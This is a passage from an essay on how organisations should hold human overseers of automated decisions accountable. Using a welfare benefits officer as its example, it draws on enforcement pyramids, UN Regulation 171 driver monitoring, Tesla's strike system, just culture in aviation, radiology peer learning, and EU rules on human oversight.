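Johann Laux, a legal scholar at the Oxford Internet Institute, bases this argument on "institutionalised distrust", an idea he takes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka. Sztompka observed that citizens can trust a democratic government partly because its constitution assumes that officials may misbehave. Elections can remove them, courts can overrule them, and no single office holds all the power. Laux argues that the people who oversee AI need oversight too, because those the law makes responsible for catching the machine's mistakes may lack the skill to do it or have reasons not to.

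Laux proposes six principles. Organisations should justify their oversight, ideally with evidence that it works, and make its methods and results public. Groups should make some decisions, as juries do, because a group is harder to corrupt than one person. People harmed by poor oversight should be able to challenge it, and Laux suggests considering legal liability for overseers who fail through intent or negligence. The other two principles apply to outside auditors, who may be lenient with a developer in the hope of another contract. Laux would rotate auditors and limit the power of any one auditing body, though he concedes that rotation loses experience.

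This supports checking the benefits officer more clearly than it supports punishing her. Laux expects all the principles that apply to a reviewer like her to reduce bad incentives, but is less certain of their effect on competence. An officer who approves a wrong recommendation because nobody taught her the rule on self-employed income will not learn it from a warning letter. Laux's case is also theoretical, and he offers no trial in which reviewers caught more errors after their organisation adopted the principles.

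### The enforcement pyramid

The theory behind an escalation ladder comes from *Responsive Regulation*, a 1992 book by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite about how governments should deal with companies that break rules. They drew enforcement as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, followed by a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, licence suspension and, at the top, permanent licence revocation. The width of each layer represents how often the regulator should need it. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up only when the company fails to respond, and moves back down when the company cooperates.

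Ayres and Braithwaite recommended this order because they thought that companies' motives are mixed and that a regulator cannot tell in advance which motive it faces. Companies that calculate what they can get away with will exploit a regulator that only persuades. But if the regulator punishes straight away, it will antagonise companies that meant to comply, and they may then do only what the letter of the law requires. On this view, persuasion works better when both sides know what the regulator can do if persuasion fails.

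For the benefits officer, the base of the pyramid might be a reminder after the first flag. After a second flag, her supervisor would go through the missed files with her. Further flags would lead to retraining, then a second reader for her decisions, then suspension of her authority to approve files, and finally dismissal.

The pyramid fits an employee less well than a company in one respect. It treats continued failure mainly as a choice that more pressure should eventually change. If the officer is trying hard and still missing errors, each step up punishes her for a failure she cannot prevent. Braithwaite's later work partly deals with this by treating the top of the pyramid as incapacitation, in which the regulator removes powers from those who cannot or will not use them safely. Suspending the officer's authority to approve files would protect claimants even if she were not to blame,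 but docking her pay as well would then be hard to justify.

### Driver monitoring under UN Regulation 171

Cars have the most developed automated ladder of warnings and sanctions. UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which steer, brake and accelerate for long periods while the driver remains responsible and has to watch the road. The original version, *UN Regulation No 171* (UNECE, 2024), says monitoring is needed because the better the system is, the less closely the driver is likely to supervise it, a reason Bainbridge might also have given. The figures below come from a stricter version, the 01 series, which became binding on 26 September 2025 in the countries that apply the regulation, according to a notice from the United Nations (2025).

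The car has to detect when the driver's hands or eyes are disengaged. Hands count as disengaged when they leave the steering wheel, and eyes when the driver looks away from every area relevant to driving at that moment. Looking at the dashboard does not count as watching the road. The car has to track gaze, but it may use head position when it temporarily cannot detect the eyes or when head position shows disengagement sooner.

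Warnings then follow on a timetable. The table shows the latest time for each step at speeds above 10 km/h, measured from when the driver looks away or lets go of the wheel. A carmaker may act sooner or skip steps.

| Step | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First request to look or hold the wheel | 5 seconds | 5 seconds, or 10 if the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road |
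| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 seconds | 15 seconds, or 20 |
| Order to take over the steering | 13 seconds | No separate deadline |
| Car begins to bring itself to a safe stop | 18 seconds | 25 seconds, or 30 |

At 130 km/h, a car covers 650 metres in 18 seconds. The deadlines therefore allow plenty of time for a driver who has dropped a phone, but they come rather late if the driver has fallen asleep.

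A carmaker may let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways at up to 130 km/h. In this hands-off mode, the deadline for the first eyes-on request shortens with speed, from 5 seconds at 60 km/h or below to 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h. The car must also issue a request if the driver's gaze has not moved for a long time, since a fixed stare may mean the driver is no longer paying attention.

Several rules are aimed at drivers who try to satisfy the monitor without paying attention. A glance back at the road can count as re-engagement after as little as 200 milliseconds. With only a five-second timer, a driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat, spending 96% of the journey looking elsewhere without a warning. The regulation therefore requires the car to respond to repeated short glances away, although it leaves much of the method to the carmaker. A driver who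 looks up after an eyes-on request, then looks away again for a second within the next two seconds, gets another request immediately. Carmakers also have to design against drivers who respond to a hands-on request by nudging the wheel without taking hold of it.

The lockout is the step on the ladder that most resembles a sanction. The car must disable the assistance for at least 30 minutes, with the powertrain running, after it begins a single emergency stop because the driver did not respond. It must do the same after at most two orders to take over that result from prolonged inattention, or at most three strengthened requests within 30 minutes. Carmakers must also set a limit on repeated ordinary requests and justify it to the approval authority. After a lockout, the car prompts the driver to read the system's instructions. The original 2024 version was much more lenient, requiring a lockout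 only after more than one emergency stop had begun in the same drive.

All of this monitoring measures the driver's body, and UNECE conceded in the 2024 text that it could not directly assess "cognitive disengagement", in which a driver looks at the road while thinking about something else. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, raises the same problem in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) and adds that the driver remains fully responsible in law however much of the driving the car does.

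The ladder is still changing. UN delegates adopted a further version, the 02 series, in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3* (2026). It combines stronger driver monitoring with wider permission for the car to start manoeuvres itself. During the drafting, China's delegate asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the head of the drafting group replied that each version added new uses rather than correcting safety failings in the previous one. The chair of the parent committee said the committee would welcome safety data. The detail of the thresholds is therefore not evidence that they work, and the best evidence on how drivers respond comes from elsewhere.

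### Tesla's strikes and suspensions

The United States is not a party to the agreement behind Regulation 171, so carmakers design their own escalation ladders for American drivers. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, first rated these safeguards, it reported that many cars did not adequately monitor whether the driver was watching the road, and that many lacked reminders that were early or forceful enough (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*).

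Tesla's escalating penalties for inattentive drivers extend beyond a single drive. Its Autopilot system issues a series of warnings and, if these fail, shuts off automated steering for the rest of the drive. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars after US regulators questioned whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers attentive. The remedy was a software update that made the warnings more prominent and added a suspension. Each forced shut-off counted as a strike, and after five strikes the driver lost the use of Autopilot for about a week. Drivers who switched the system off themselves did not receive a strike, which was sensible because taking over is what a supervising driver should do.

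In April 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, began to examine how well the recall had worked, according to IoT World Today's *Study Finds Drivers Distracted by Automated Technology*. Meanwhile, Tesla relied more on a camera inside the car and less on the steering wheel to judge attention, and let drivers clear strikes by going a period without new ones. Unlike a steering sensor, a camera can catch a driver who holds the wheel while reading a phone.

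By late 2025 Tesla was also relaxing its monitoring in some conditions. That December its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that the latest version of its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), would let drivers text at the wheel depending on the surrounding traffic. Most American states ban texting while driving, and the UN's rules had just become stricter, with earlier lockouts. A company that sells the automation and disciplines its users has a commercial reason to keep the discipline tolerable. A welfare office with a backlog has a similar reason to be lenient when its fastest reviewers are also its least careful.

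### How drivers adapt to reminders

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 as their own car for a month, after half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour on the road. Cameras recorded the driver's face, the seat area, the display and the view ahead. Trained annotators marked, frame by frame, where drivers looked, what their hands did and whether they were doing anything besides driving.

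In these cars, Autopilot judged attention by whether the driver applied a slight turning force to the wheel. If it detected none, the display showed a small icon of two hands and a flashing blue light. The second warning added one short tone, and the third added two. At the last step, the car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of automated steering for the rest of the drive.

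Over the month, the drivers triggered 3,858 reminders on 1,233 trips, as well as 16 lockouts. They drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, according to Electronics360, a trade news site, so they received a reminder about once every three miles. CarSifu's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* reports that they usually responded by nudging the wheel, in about three seconds on average.

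The drivers clearly learned from the escalating warnings. As the weeks passed they responded faster and were locked out less often, and fewer reminders escalated in the second half of the study than in the first. But they also triggered more first-stage reminders and spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things. A supervisor who saw only the response times, escalations and lockouts would have thought the drivers were becoming more careful. Mueller and colleagues conclude that people had learned the sequence well enough to find "windows of opportunity" between alerts. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes how some went on with what they were doing and broke off just long enough to stop the next warning. The institute's president, David Harkey, said drivers had learned that "paying attention means nudging the steering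 wheel every few seconds".

The study's fourteen participants, twelve of them men, are too few to represent drivers in general, and there was no comparison group that drove without reminders. Growing trust in the car might have made them look away more often even without the reminders. The cars also ran software from 2021 and 2022, before the recall, so the study did not test week-long suspensions. A separate study of Volvo's Pilot Assist suggests that familiarity is not the only cause of distraction. According to IIHS, one of its three groups of drivers was distracted more than 30% of the time from the start, and was about as likely to do other things in the second fortnight as in the first.

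Even so, drivers in the Tesla study improved on the behaviour the car measured but got worse on other behaviour, and that pattern is hard to dismiss. Mueller and colleagues argue that if people can learn a system's limits so precisely, better limits should teach them better habits. That seems right as far as it goes, and Regulation 171's rules on repeated glances and nudged wheels are attempts at such limits. The welfare office should likewise base penalties on something an idle officer cannot fake, such as catching seeded errors, rather than on short review times.

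### Facial recognition in Detroit

Detroit's police department offers an example of discipline when the operator is an employee. In January 2020 its officers arrested Robert Williams outside his home for a watch theft he had not committed. Facial recognition software had matched a still from a shop's security video to an old driver's licence photo of him. A security contractor who had seen only the video had then picked his photo out of a police line-up.

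The city settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. Under the settlement, police may not arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition result or go straight from a result to a photo line-up. They first need independent evidence that links the person to the crime. The line-up restriction matters because the software selects faces that resemble the culprit, and a witness is likely to choose such a face. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's errors and to audit its past use in obtaining arrest warrants.

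The department already had strict penalties for misusing facial recognition. Its 2019 directive limited the software to violent crimes and home invasions, and banned using it on live video or to check immigration status. Any violation counted as major misconduct, and the stated remedy for misuse was dismissal.

The Detroit rules avoid much of the trouble with measuring attention because they punish a forbidden step rather than carelessness. An auditor can read a warrant application and see whether it rests on anything besides the match. The benefits office could similarly forbid officers to stop a payment for undeclared income without opening the payslips. Such rules are easy to explain and enforce, but people can comply with them and still reason badly. For example, a detective can add thin corroboration to a match he has already decided to believe.

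Detroit's penalties also start very near the top of the enforcement pyramid. Ayres and Braithwaite warned that a regulator whose only penalty is drastic will often be unwilling to use it, and that the people it regulates will come to expect this. Dismissal suits an officer who secretly runs a neighbour's photo through the software. A supervisor seems less likely to dismiss a detective who misjudged whether one piece of evidence was independent enough, and may well do nothing if there is no smaller penalty.

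### What a fair ladder needs

Operators need notice of what the office measures, what triggers a flag and what happens after one. The office can announce that it plants errors without revealing which ones. Explanation also seems to make sanctions easier to accept. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports on a survey of people who used partial automation. A slim majority of the Tesla and General Motors owners who had been locked out found it irritating, but once the purpose was explained, most respondents agreed that lockouts would make them feel safer. The respondents were judging a car feature, and people may be less tolerant when their jobs are at stake.

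A harsher penalty requires stronger proof. One failed test can justify a reminder, which only briefly annoys a careful operator, but suspension needs much more evidence. Requiring several failures in a row protects careful operators, but it also misses some inattentive ones. If inattentive operators each have an 80% chance of failing any given test, only about half will fail three in a row. The office can catch the others only by testing for longer or by reading their files, and in the meantime their mistakes harm claimants.

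A person should examine every flag before it counts against anyone. Electronics360 reports that about half of the Autopilot reminders in the IIHS study came when drivers had one hand on the wheel but were not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Those reminders were only a minor annoyance, but an automated reprimand for a benefits officer who had read the payslips on paper would go on her record. Laux argues that two people are almost always too few for pooled judgement to improve a decision, so a panel deciding on a suspension should have at least three members.

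The officer also needs a right of appeal to someone who did not issue the sanction, with access to the files and logs behind it. Tesla's strike system shows the risk of having no appeal. Tesla told owners that it counted strikes by "you, or another driver of your vehicle", so a careful owner could lose Autopilot for a week because of a careless spouse. If welfare officers share a login, one could similarly be sanctioned for a colleague's conduct, with more serious consequences.

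Finally, penalties have to expire. Regulation 171 allows the driver to use the system again after the lockout, and Tesla removes old strikes after a period without new ones. The office could likewise delete a flag after six months without a new one. Otherwise careful operators would accumulate flags by chance, and a manager looking for someone to dismiss could use those flags as a pretext.

### Where the comparison with drivers fails

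When a car detects that its driver is looking at her phone, it can sound a loud alarm so that she looks up while the danger is still avoidable. A benefits officer learns that she missed a seeded error only after she has made the decision, and she learns about a real one perhaps months later, if ever. Warnings, suspension and discipline can therefore change only how she handles future files, so they depend on her memory and motivation.

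Driver monitors also come closer to measuring supervision than monitors of claims officers do. A driver who is not looking at the road is almost certainly not supervising the car, though a driver can look at the road without attending to it. No posture or eye movement is as necessary to judging a claim. An experienced officer might spot a wrong recommendation from two lines of the file, while a new one might read every page and miss it. People also broadly agree on what a driver should watch, but two competent officers can disagree about whether a claimant's household has really changed.

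A driver who is locked out of the automation can still steer the car home herself, but an officer who is suspended from work loses income, and her colleagues must take on her files, which leaves them less time for their own. A closer equivalent of the driver's lockout would be to withhold the system's recommendations for a week and have the officer decide a batch of claims unaided. This would be slower, but it would make her read the files and give her the practice that Bainbridge thought operators needed. It would not suit an officer who does not know the rules.

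Drivers can also turn the assistance off when they are tired, whereas the officer cannot refuse the AI system or set her own caseload. If the office gives her 2,000 files a month instead of 1,000, she will have less than five minutes for each, however conscientious she is. A penalty for inattention would then punish her for her employer's decision.

The last difference is that an inattentive driver may die in a crash, while an inattentive officer is in no physical danger. If the incentive argument is right, drivers should therefore need much less outside pressure to stay alert. Yet the drivers in the Tesla study looked away more as the month went on, even though their own lives were at risk. Perhaps the danger felt remote because the car nearly always steered correctly. In that case, frequent small penalties might keep officers alert even though the remote risk of a crash did not keep drivers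 alert. But if attention drifts because supervising a reliable machine is hard to sustain, threatening officers' jobs will not help much more than the threat of a crash helped the drivers.

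## The case for feedback without punishment

The incentive argument leaves out the possibility that penalties may frighten an officer into not telling the office what went wrong. Suppose the benefits officer agrees to stop a payment, then realises a few days later that the system had counted a one-off payment of arrears as regular income. If she reports this, the office can restore the claimant's money and search for other claims with the same fault. If the system makes that mistake in one claim in 500, an office whose 200 officers each handle 1,000 claims a month has about 400 such claims every month. But an officer who expects a mark on her record has good reason to correct the one file quietly, or to leave it alone.

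People who hold this view treat an error mainly as information about the system around the officer, including the software, forms, caseload and training. The officer usually knows more than anyone about how the mistake happened, and the office depends on her willingness to explain it. Disciplining her might make her more careful, but the next officer would still face the same misleading screen.

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, found early evidence for this in hospitals. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she expected better-led nursing units to make fewer medication errors, but their recorded error rates were higher. She attributed this to nurses in those units being more willing to report and discuss mistakes. She studied only eight units, too few to be conclusive, but an office that takes a low count of reported errors as good news may likewise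 be overlooking errors that go unreported.

In 2001 Denmark passed a law that protected air traffic controllers from punishment for incidents they reported. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), from the Global Aviation Information Network, the Danish air navigation service received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, so most of the new reports concerned less serious events. Danish airspace is unlikely to have become so much more dangerous in a year, but the law also made reporting compulsory, so protection from punishment may explain only part of the increase.

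### Honest error, risky habit and recklessness

Most supporters of this view favour a just culture, a safety policy under which people can report and study honest mistakes without punishment, but recklessness still has consequences. The psychologist James Reason popularised the idea in the 1990s. David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, wrote a primer on it for hospital executives in 2001. He later divided unsafe conduct into human error, at-risk behaviour and reckless behaviour. Under his scheme, managers should console people who make an error, coach those who have drifted into a risky habit, and punish the reckless.

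The benefits officer makes an honest error if she opens the payslips, misreads a date and agrees to stop a payment that should continue. She did check, so the office should correct the claim and perhaps make the date easier to read.

An operator who no longer opens the payslips when the system reports high confidence has a risky habit. The system has been right every time she checked, her colleagues skip the payslips too, and she believes the shortcut is safe. Coaching would mean showing her cases where the system reported high confidence but was wrong, and removing any incentive for the shortcut, such as a daily target.

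An operator is reckless if she writes a program that approves her whole queue, knowing that some of the recommendations will be wrong and that families will lose money. The office can fairly discipline her because she understood the risk and chose to ignore it.

These judgements depend on what the officer knew and chose rather than on the harm that followed. That matters a great deal when the system is usually right, because an office that acts only after harm will often discipline the wrong person. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, an officer who approves 50 files unread has about a 36% chance of approving no errors, while a careful colleague may misread one date and leave a family unable to pay its rent.

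For difficult cases, Reason recommended a substitution test, in which a manager asks whether other people with the same training would have acted the same way. If so, blaming the individual is probably a mistake. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, argued in *Just Culture* (2007) that no line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct exists for managers to discover, so it matters most who has the authority to draw it. A supervisor who set the daily target has an interest in blaming a missed error on recklessness rather than on a habit that the target encouraged.

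### Flight data and voluntary reports in aviation

Airlines have put these ideas into practice by limiting who can connect a mistake to a name. In the United States, Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) uses recordings of speed, height, rate of descent and other measurements from routine flights. Software records an event when a measurement passes a set limit, such as when an aircraft comes in to land too fast. Analysts study the events without the pilots' names. A gatekeeper, usually a pilot trusted by the union, can identify the crew for a limited time and ask them what happened.

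Airlines remove the names from the data before sharing it with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Under a rule it adopted in 2001, the FAA does not use data from an approved programme to take enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except over criminal or deliberate acts. The rule does not restrict how airlines discipline their own employees, so pilots' unions negotiate separate agreements on discipline. The European Union requires a similar, non-punitive monitoring programme for aeroplanes above 27 tonnes.

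The recordings are most useful when they show many crews doing the same thing. The gatekeeper can talk to a single pilot who lands too fast, but if dozens of crews come in too fast at the same airport, the approach procedure is the more likely cause. A welfare office could similarly discover, without identifying anyone, that thirty officers had missed the same fault with arrears.

Flight data do not record what the crew were thinking, so American airlines also use the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which employees report their own mistakes. A committee with one member each from the FAA, the airline and usually the union reads every report and decides by consensus whether to accept it. If it accepts the report, the FAA does not seek a legal penalty for an inadvertent violation. The programme excludes intentional disregard for safety, criminal activity, drug or alcohol use and deliberate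 falsification. The committee can require retraining, and an employee who fails to complete it can lose the protection.

Such a programme depends on employees trusting that they will be protected from discipline. In 2008 the pilots' programme at American Airlines lapsed because the company and the union could not agree on how far a report should protect the pilot who filed it. The FAA still offered its own promise of protection, but that could not replace a promise from the employer.

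The EU wrote a similar promise into law in Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015. Aviation staff must report certain serious occurrences within 72 hours and may report others voluntarily. Within a company, only designated staff handle the reporter's personal details, which they may share with colleagues only when an investigation absolutely requires it. National databases may not contain names. Employers may not penalise staff for what they report, or for what a colleague reports about them.

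The protection does not cover wilful misconduct. It also does not cover a manifest and serious disregard of an obvious risk, combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility, if this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. National criminal law still applies, so a pilot who reports an incident could still be prosecuted. Each company must consult staff representatives and write down how it will apply these principles, and employees can complain to a national body if the company breaks them.

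A welfare office could copy much of this. Officers would appear in the monitoring records under codes, a staff representative would hold the list of names, and a joint committee would read the reports. Anonymity would be harder to keep than at a large airline, because a supervisor could tell whose record it was if only one officer in the district handled self-employed claimants.

### Peer learning in radiology

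Radiology resembles the benefits officer's work more than flying does, because radiologists judge one case after another and may never hear that they missed something. In 2002 the American College of Radiology introduced a peer review system called RADPEER. When a patient returns for a new scan, the radiologist compares it with the old one and scores the colleague's earlier report, from agreement to a clear miss. Hospitals could use the totals when assessing a doctor's competence.

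Reviewers gave nearly every report the top score. Most of the reports were no doubt correct, but critics suspected that radiologists were also reluctant to mark down colleagues who would later score them. The scores were also unreliable. *Interrater Agreement in the Evaluation of Discrepant Imaging Findings With the Radpeer System* (Bender, Linnau and colleagues, 2012) found poor agreement among several radiologists who scored the same disputed cases.

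In *Peer Feedback, Learning, and Improvement*, Larson, Donnelly and colleagues (2017) argued for replacing scored peer review with peer learning. Radiologists submit cases that others could learn from, both excellent catches and misses, and nobody assigns a score. The radiologist who wrote the report receives private feedback, and the department discusses the case at a meeting without naming anyone. Managers deal with doubts about a doctor's competence through a separate process.

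The evidence that feedback without punishment improves reporting is fairly good. Departments that switched to it generally received more useful cases, and their radiologists preferred it. *Random Versus Nonrandom Peer Review* (Itri, Donithan and Patel, 2018) found that cases chosen because someone had noticed a problem revealed more significant errors than randomly chosen ones. However, a department could choose cases this way and still score them, so that result shows the value of choosing cases well rather than of removing scores.

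The evidence on detection is much weaker. Evaluations have mostly counted submitted cases and surveyed staff, often before and after a change in a single department, which doesn't show whether radiologists missed fewer tumours afterward. Peer learning also makes this harder to measure, because a department that stops sampling cases at random can no longer estimate how often its radiologists are wrong. A welfare office that adopted peer learning would also need to keep running random audits or seeding errors.

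### What two European regulators recommend

Data protection regulators have begun to apply similar principles to people who review automated decisions. Under the heading "Failures trigger systemic reviews, not scapegoating", the May 2026 checklist from the EDPS, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, recommends a step-by-step root-cause analysis after each failure. It also advises organisations to act on the lessons and add them to staff training, and to reconsider how people oversee the system whenever they update it, because a change in its logic can make earlier training obsolete.

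The EDPS also recommends giving operators a formal "stop-the-line" authority to halt the entire system over a suspected systemic problem without risk of reprisal. The phrase comes from car factories, where a worker who sees a defect can stop the assembly line. With this authority, the benefits officer could suspend all proposals to stop payments after finding the arrears fault in three files, until someone had investigated. This is a much greater power than overriding her own files, since a false alarm would delay the whole office's work.

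The checklist explicitly protects an operator who halts the system, but gives no equivalent assurance to one who overrides a single decision or admits to missing an error. It also recommends recording every override and reporting error detection rates to management. Managers can use those figures to spot a failing system, but if the figures identify individual operators, managers can just as easily use them to rank staff. The checklist is a self-assessment tool, not a test of legal compliance, so ignoring its advice on scapegoating would not in itself break the law.

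The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, observed in its March 2025 consultation draft that people may hesitate to go against an algorithm if their employer holds them accountable for wrong decisions. It therefore wrote that a reviewer should have the authority to disagree and should "not be punished for making a mistake". It added that reviewers could still face consequences for incorrect decisions, because the organisation has to be able to assess the quality of their work.

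Those two statements are compatible only if "consequences" can mean something other than punishment, or if some incorrect decisions are more than mistakes. Just culture allows both. An officer who misreads a date might have to take a refresher course, while one who automates her approvals might lose her job. But the draft did not make that distinction. An officer told that she will not be punished but may face consequences could reasonably assume the worst, and even compulsory retraining can feel like a penalty.

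The regulator also warned that monitoring itself can make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm openly, and suggested that organisations could prevent this through the way they conduct and explain it. The draft cited Polish job centres, where staff feared having to justify their corrections. An officer may likewise be reluctant to override the algorithm if her office logs a reason for every override but none for an approval, whatever its policy on punishment.

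Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) summarizes the responses to the draft. Several respondents asked how to avoid making the reviewer responsible for the whole process. One suggestion was to let reviewers record that they disagree with the algorithm. This would help a reviewer who doubts a recommendation but lacks the evidence to override it, and a cluster of such doubts could point to a fault before anyone had proved it.

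The final guidance came out on 23 July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention in automated* (2025), it calls for real authority to override, manageable workloads and monitoring that includes override rates. Neither that summary nor the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens press release mentions punishment, so the passage on mistakes and consequences is best read as the regulator's position in the draft.

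The two regulators' recommendations fit together reasonably well as a just culture. Organisations would investigate the system first, protect people who object, and still check the quality of their work. But neither regulator specifies who sees the names, as aviation does. Without a gatekeeper or a rule on when protection lapses, an officer has to trust that her manager will use a record of her mistakes only to help her.

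### Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 sets binding rules, rather than advice, on human oversight at companies that organise work through apps, such as food delivery and ride-hailing services. These companies use automated systems to assign jobs, rate workers and suggest whom to suspend. Article 10 requires them to have enough people to oversee those systems, with the competence, training and authority to override them. A person must take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

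Overseers can decide whether someone keeps an income. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that nearly a third of platform workers in a Human Rights Watch survey in Texas said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and that nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. But an overseer who restores many accounts may cost the company money or annoy the managers who bought the system.

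Article 10(2) protects overseers from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment "where they exercise their functions". Those words clearly cover an overseer who reinstates a courier against the company's wishes, and they should also cover one who examines a case properly and gets it wrong. It is less clear whether they cover someone who approves every suspension without reading it. A broad reading would protect her because she was doing her job at the time, but a narrow one would not, because her function is oversight and she did not exercise it.

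The narrow reading seems more likely to prevail. EU data protection law similarly bars companies from dismissing or penalising their data protection officers for performing their tasks. In *Leistritz* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice held that countries may give these officers stronger protection, but not so strong that a company cannot dismiss one who fails to carry out those tasks. If courts treat overseers the same way, a platform could still discipline an overseer who persistently rubber-stamps decisions, but it would have to show that it disciplined her for her approvals rather than her objections.

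It could be difficult to prove whether a company dismissed an overseer for her overrides. If a platform worker presents facts suggesting a dismissal for exercising rights under the directive, Article 23 requires the platform to prove its reasons. This rule does not cover an overseer who is an ordinary office employee. A company that disliked her overrides might cite her slow pace instead, and she would have to rely on national law to challenge the dismissal.

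Most overseers cannot yet rely on Article 10. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. About ten more had finished consultations or published plans. ELTA's *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas* reports that Lithuania's parliament voted only on 1 December, and 15min's *Nuo sausio* reports that the country's changes take effect in January.

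Simet and Bacciarelli report that on the eve of the deadline, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft, and France's labour minister had said that France would be late. The Court of Justice can fine countries for such delays. Meanwhile, an overseer at a private company gains little, because a directive binds governments and an employee generally cannot enforce it directly against a private employer. The benefits officer would gain nothing even in Estonia, because a welfare office is not a labour platform.

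### Persistent rubber-stamping

Critics of this approach object that some officers know they are not reading the files. Feedback helps people who are trying, as it did Mackworth's watchkeepers, who held their performance better when they were told how they were doing. But an officer who has decided that the work is not worth her time learns nothing new from hearing that she missed an error, and if there are no other consequences, she has no reason to change.

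Voluntary reporting will not identify an officer who approves a wrong recommendation unread, because she does not know that she has anything to report. A pilot who lands too fast, by contrast, usually notices. Instead of relying on self-reports, any non-punitive scheme for reviewers therefore needs an equivalent of flight data, such as seeded errors or an audit.

Under just culture, the same conduct can change category, which answers the critics. Approving files unread may begin as a risky habit. But if an operator's supervisor has shown her the harm, reduced her caseload to a manageable level and offered training, and she still approves everything in seconds, she is consciously ignoring a known risk. She then loses her protection, much as an airline employee does after refusing the retraining that an ASAP committee requires.

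Anonymity makes this harder to put into practice. If a monthly test of 20 seeded errors had the reliability estimated from the airport data, the office would need almost eleven months of results to judge one officer fairly. A gatekeeper who deleted the names every few weeks would protect careful officers but prevent anyone from seeing that the same person kept failing. One compromise is to give each officer a permanent code and let the gatekeeper reveal the name only after a pattern of failures has lasted long enough to rule out bad luck. The office would have to tell officers about that limit in advance, or its promise of anonymity would be false.

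The office can also protect claimants before it decides whether anyone deserves punishment, by adding a second reader or moving the officer to other work. But if she really is shirking, her colleagues take on her files while she keeps her salary, and others may conclude that careless work leads to a lighter load. The critics are therefore right that feedback without any possible penalty fails against a small number of people.

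How much that failure matters depends on how many such people there are. Suppose each of the office's 200 officers receives 20 errors a month. Ten officers catch none of them, and the other 190 are careful and catch 80%. The ten miss 200 errors a month, and the careful majority miss 760. If discipline made the ten as good as everyone else, the office would catch 160 more errors a month. If honest reporting led to a clearer screen, and the majority then caught 85% of errors instead of 80%, the office would catch 190 more. If the threat of discipline discouraged those reports, the office could lose more than it gained.

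The calculation gives a different result if rubber-stamping is common. In Anthropic's test, people refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. If officers performed like that, most missed errors would come from people who were barely checking. Feedback alone would then look inadequate, but so would disciplining individuals. Under Reason's substitution test, an officer who does what nearly all her colleagues do is a poor candidate for punishment, and the office should examine her caseload and its own targets before her record.

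## The case for holding the organisation responsible

A person deserves blame for a mistake only if they could have avoided it. People who want organisations to answer for wrong automated decisions apply this principle to operators. The welfare office, which chose the AI system and set the caseload, had far more power than the benefits officer to prevent the errors she missed.

The dispute is mainly about whom to discipline, fine or prosecute, and less about who pays compensation. In most legal systems, an employer has to compensate people whom its staff negligently harm while working, so a family that wrongly lost a payment would normally claim against the office rather than the individual officer.

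### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named what happens when people ignore this principle. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a human role that absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, protecting the system and the organisation behind it rather than the nearest person.

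One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained from the reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the command to close, so the operators thought it was shut, and they took more than two hours to stop the leak. Meanwhile, they cut the flow of emergency cooling water because another instrument appeared to show that the reactor had too much. A presidential commission concluded that the operators had turned a minor fault into a serious accident, but it also criticised their training, their written procedures and the design of the control room.

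Elish also discusses the Air France airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft. Much as Bainbridge had predicted, automation had left the crew with little practice at the skill they now needed, flying by hand at high altitude. Many accounts nevertheless treated the crash as simply pilot error.

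These are a few famous accidents, so they cannot show how often operators take blame that belongs to someone else. Not every operator was blameless, either. The Air France crew had working controls and several minutes to recover. Deciding how much blame an operator deserves requires some test of how much control they had.

### When an operator can fairly be blamed

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) provides a basis for holding the organisation responsible. In it, Sterz, Baum and colleagues argue that oversight is effective only if the overseer has the power to affect the system and its results, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

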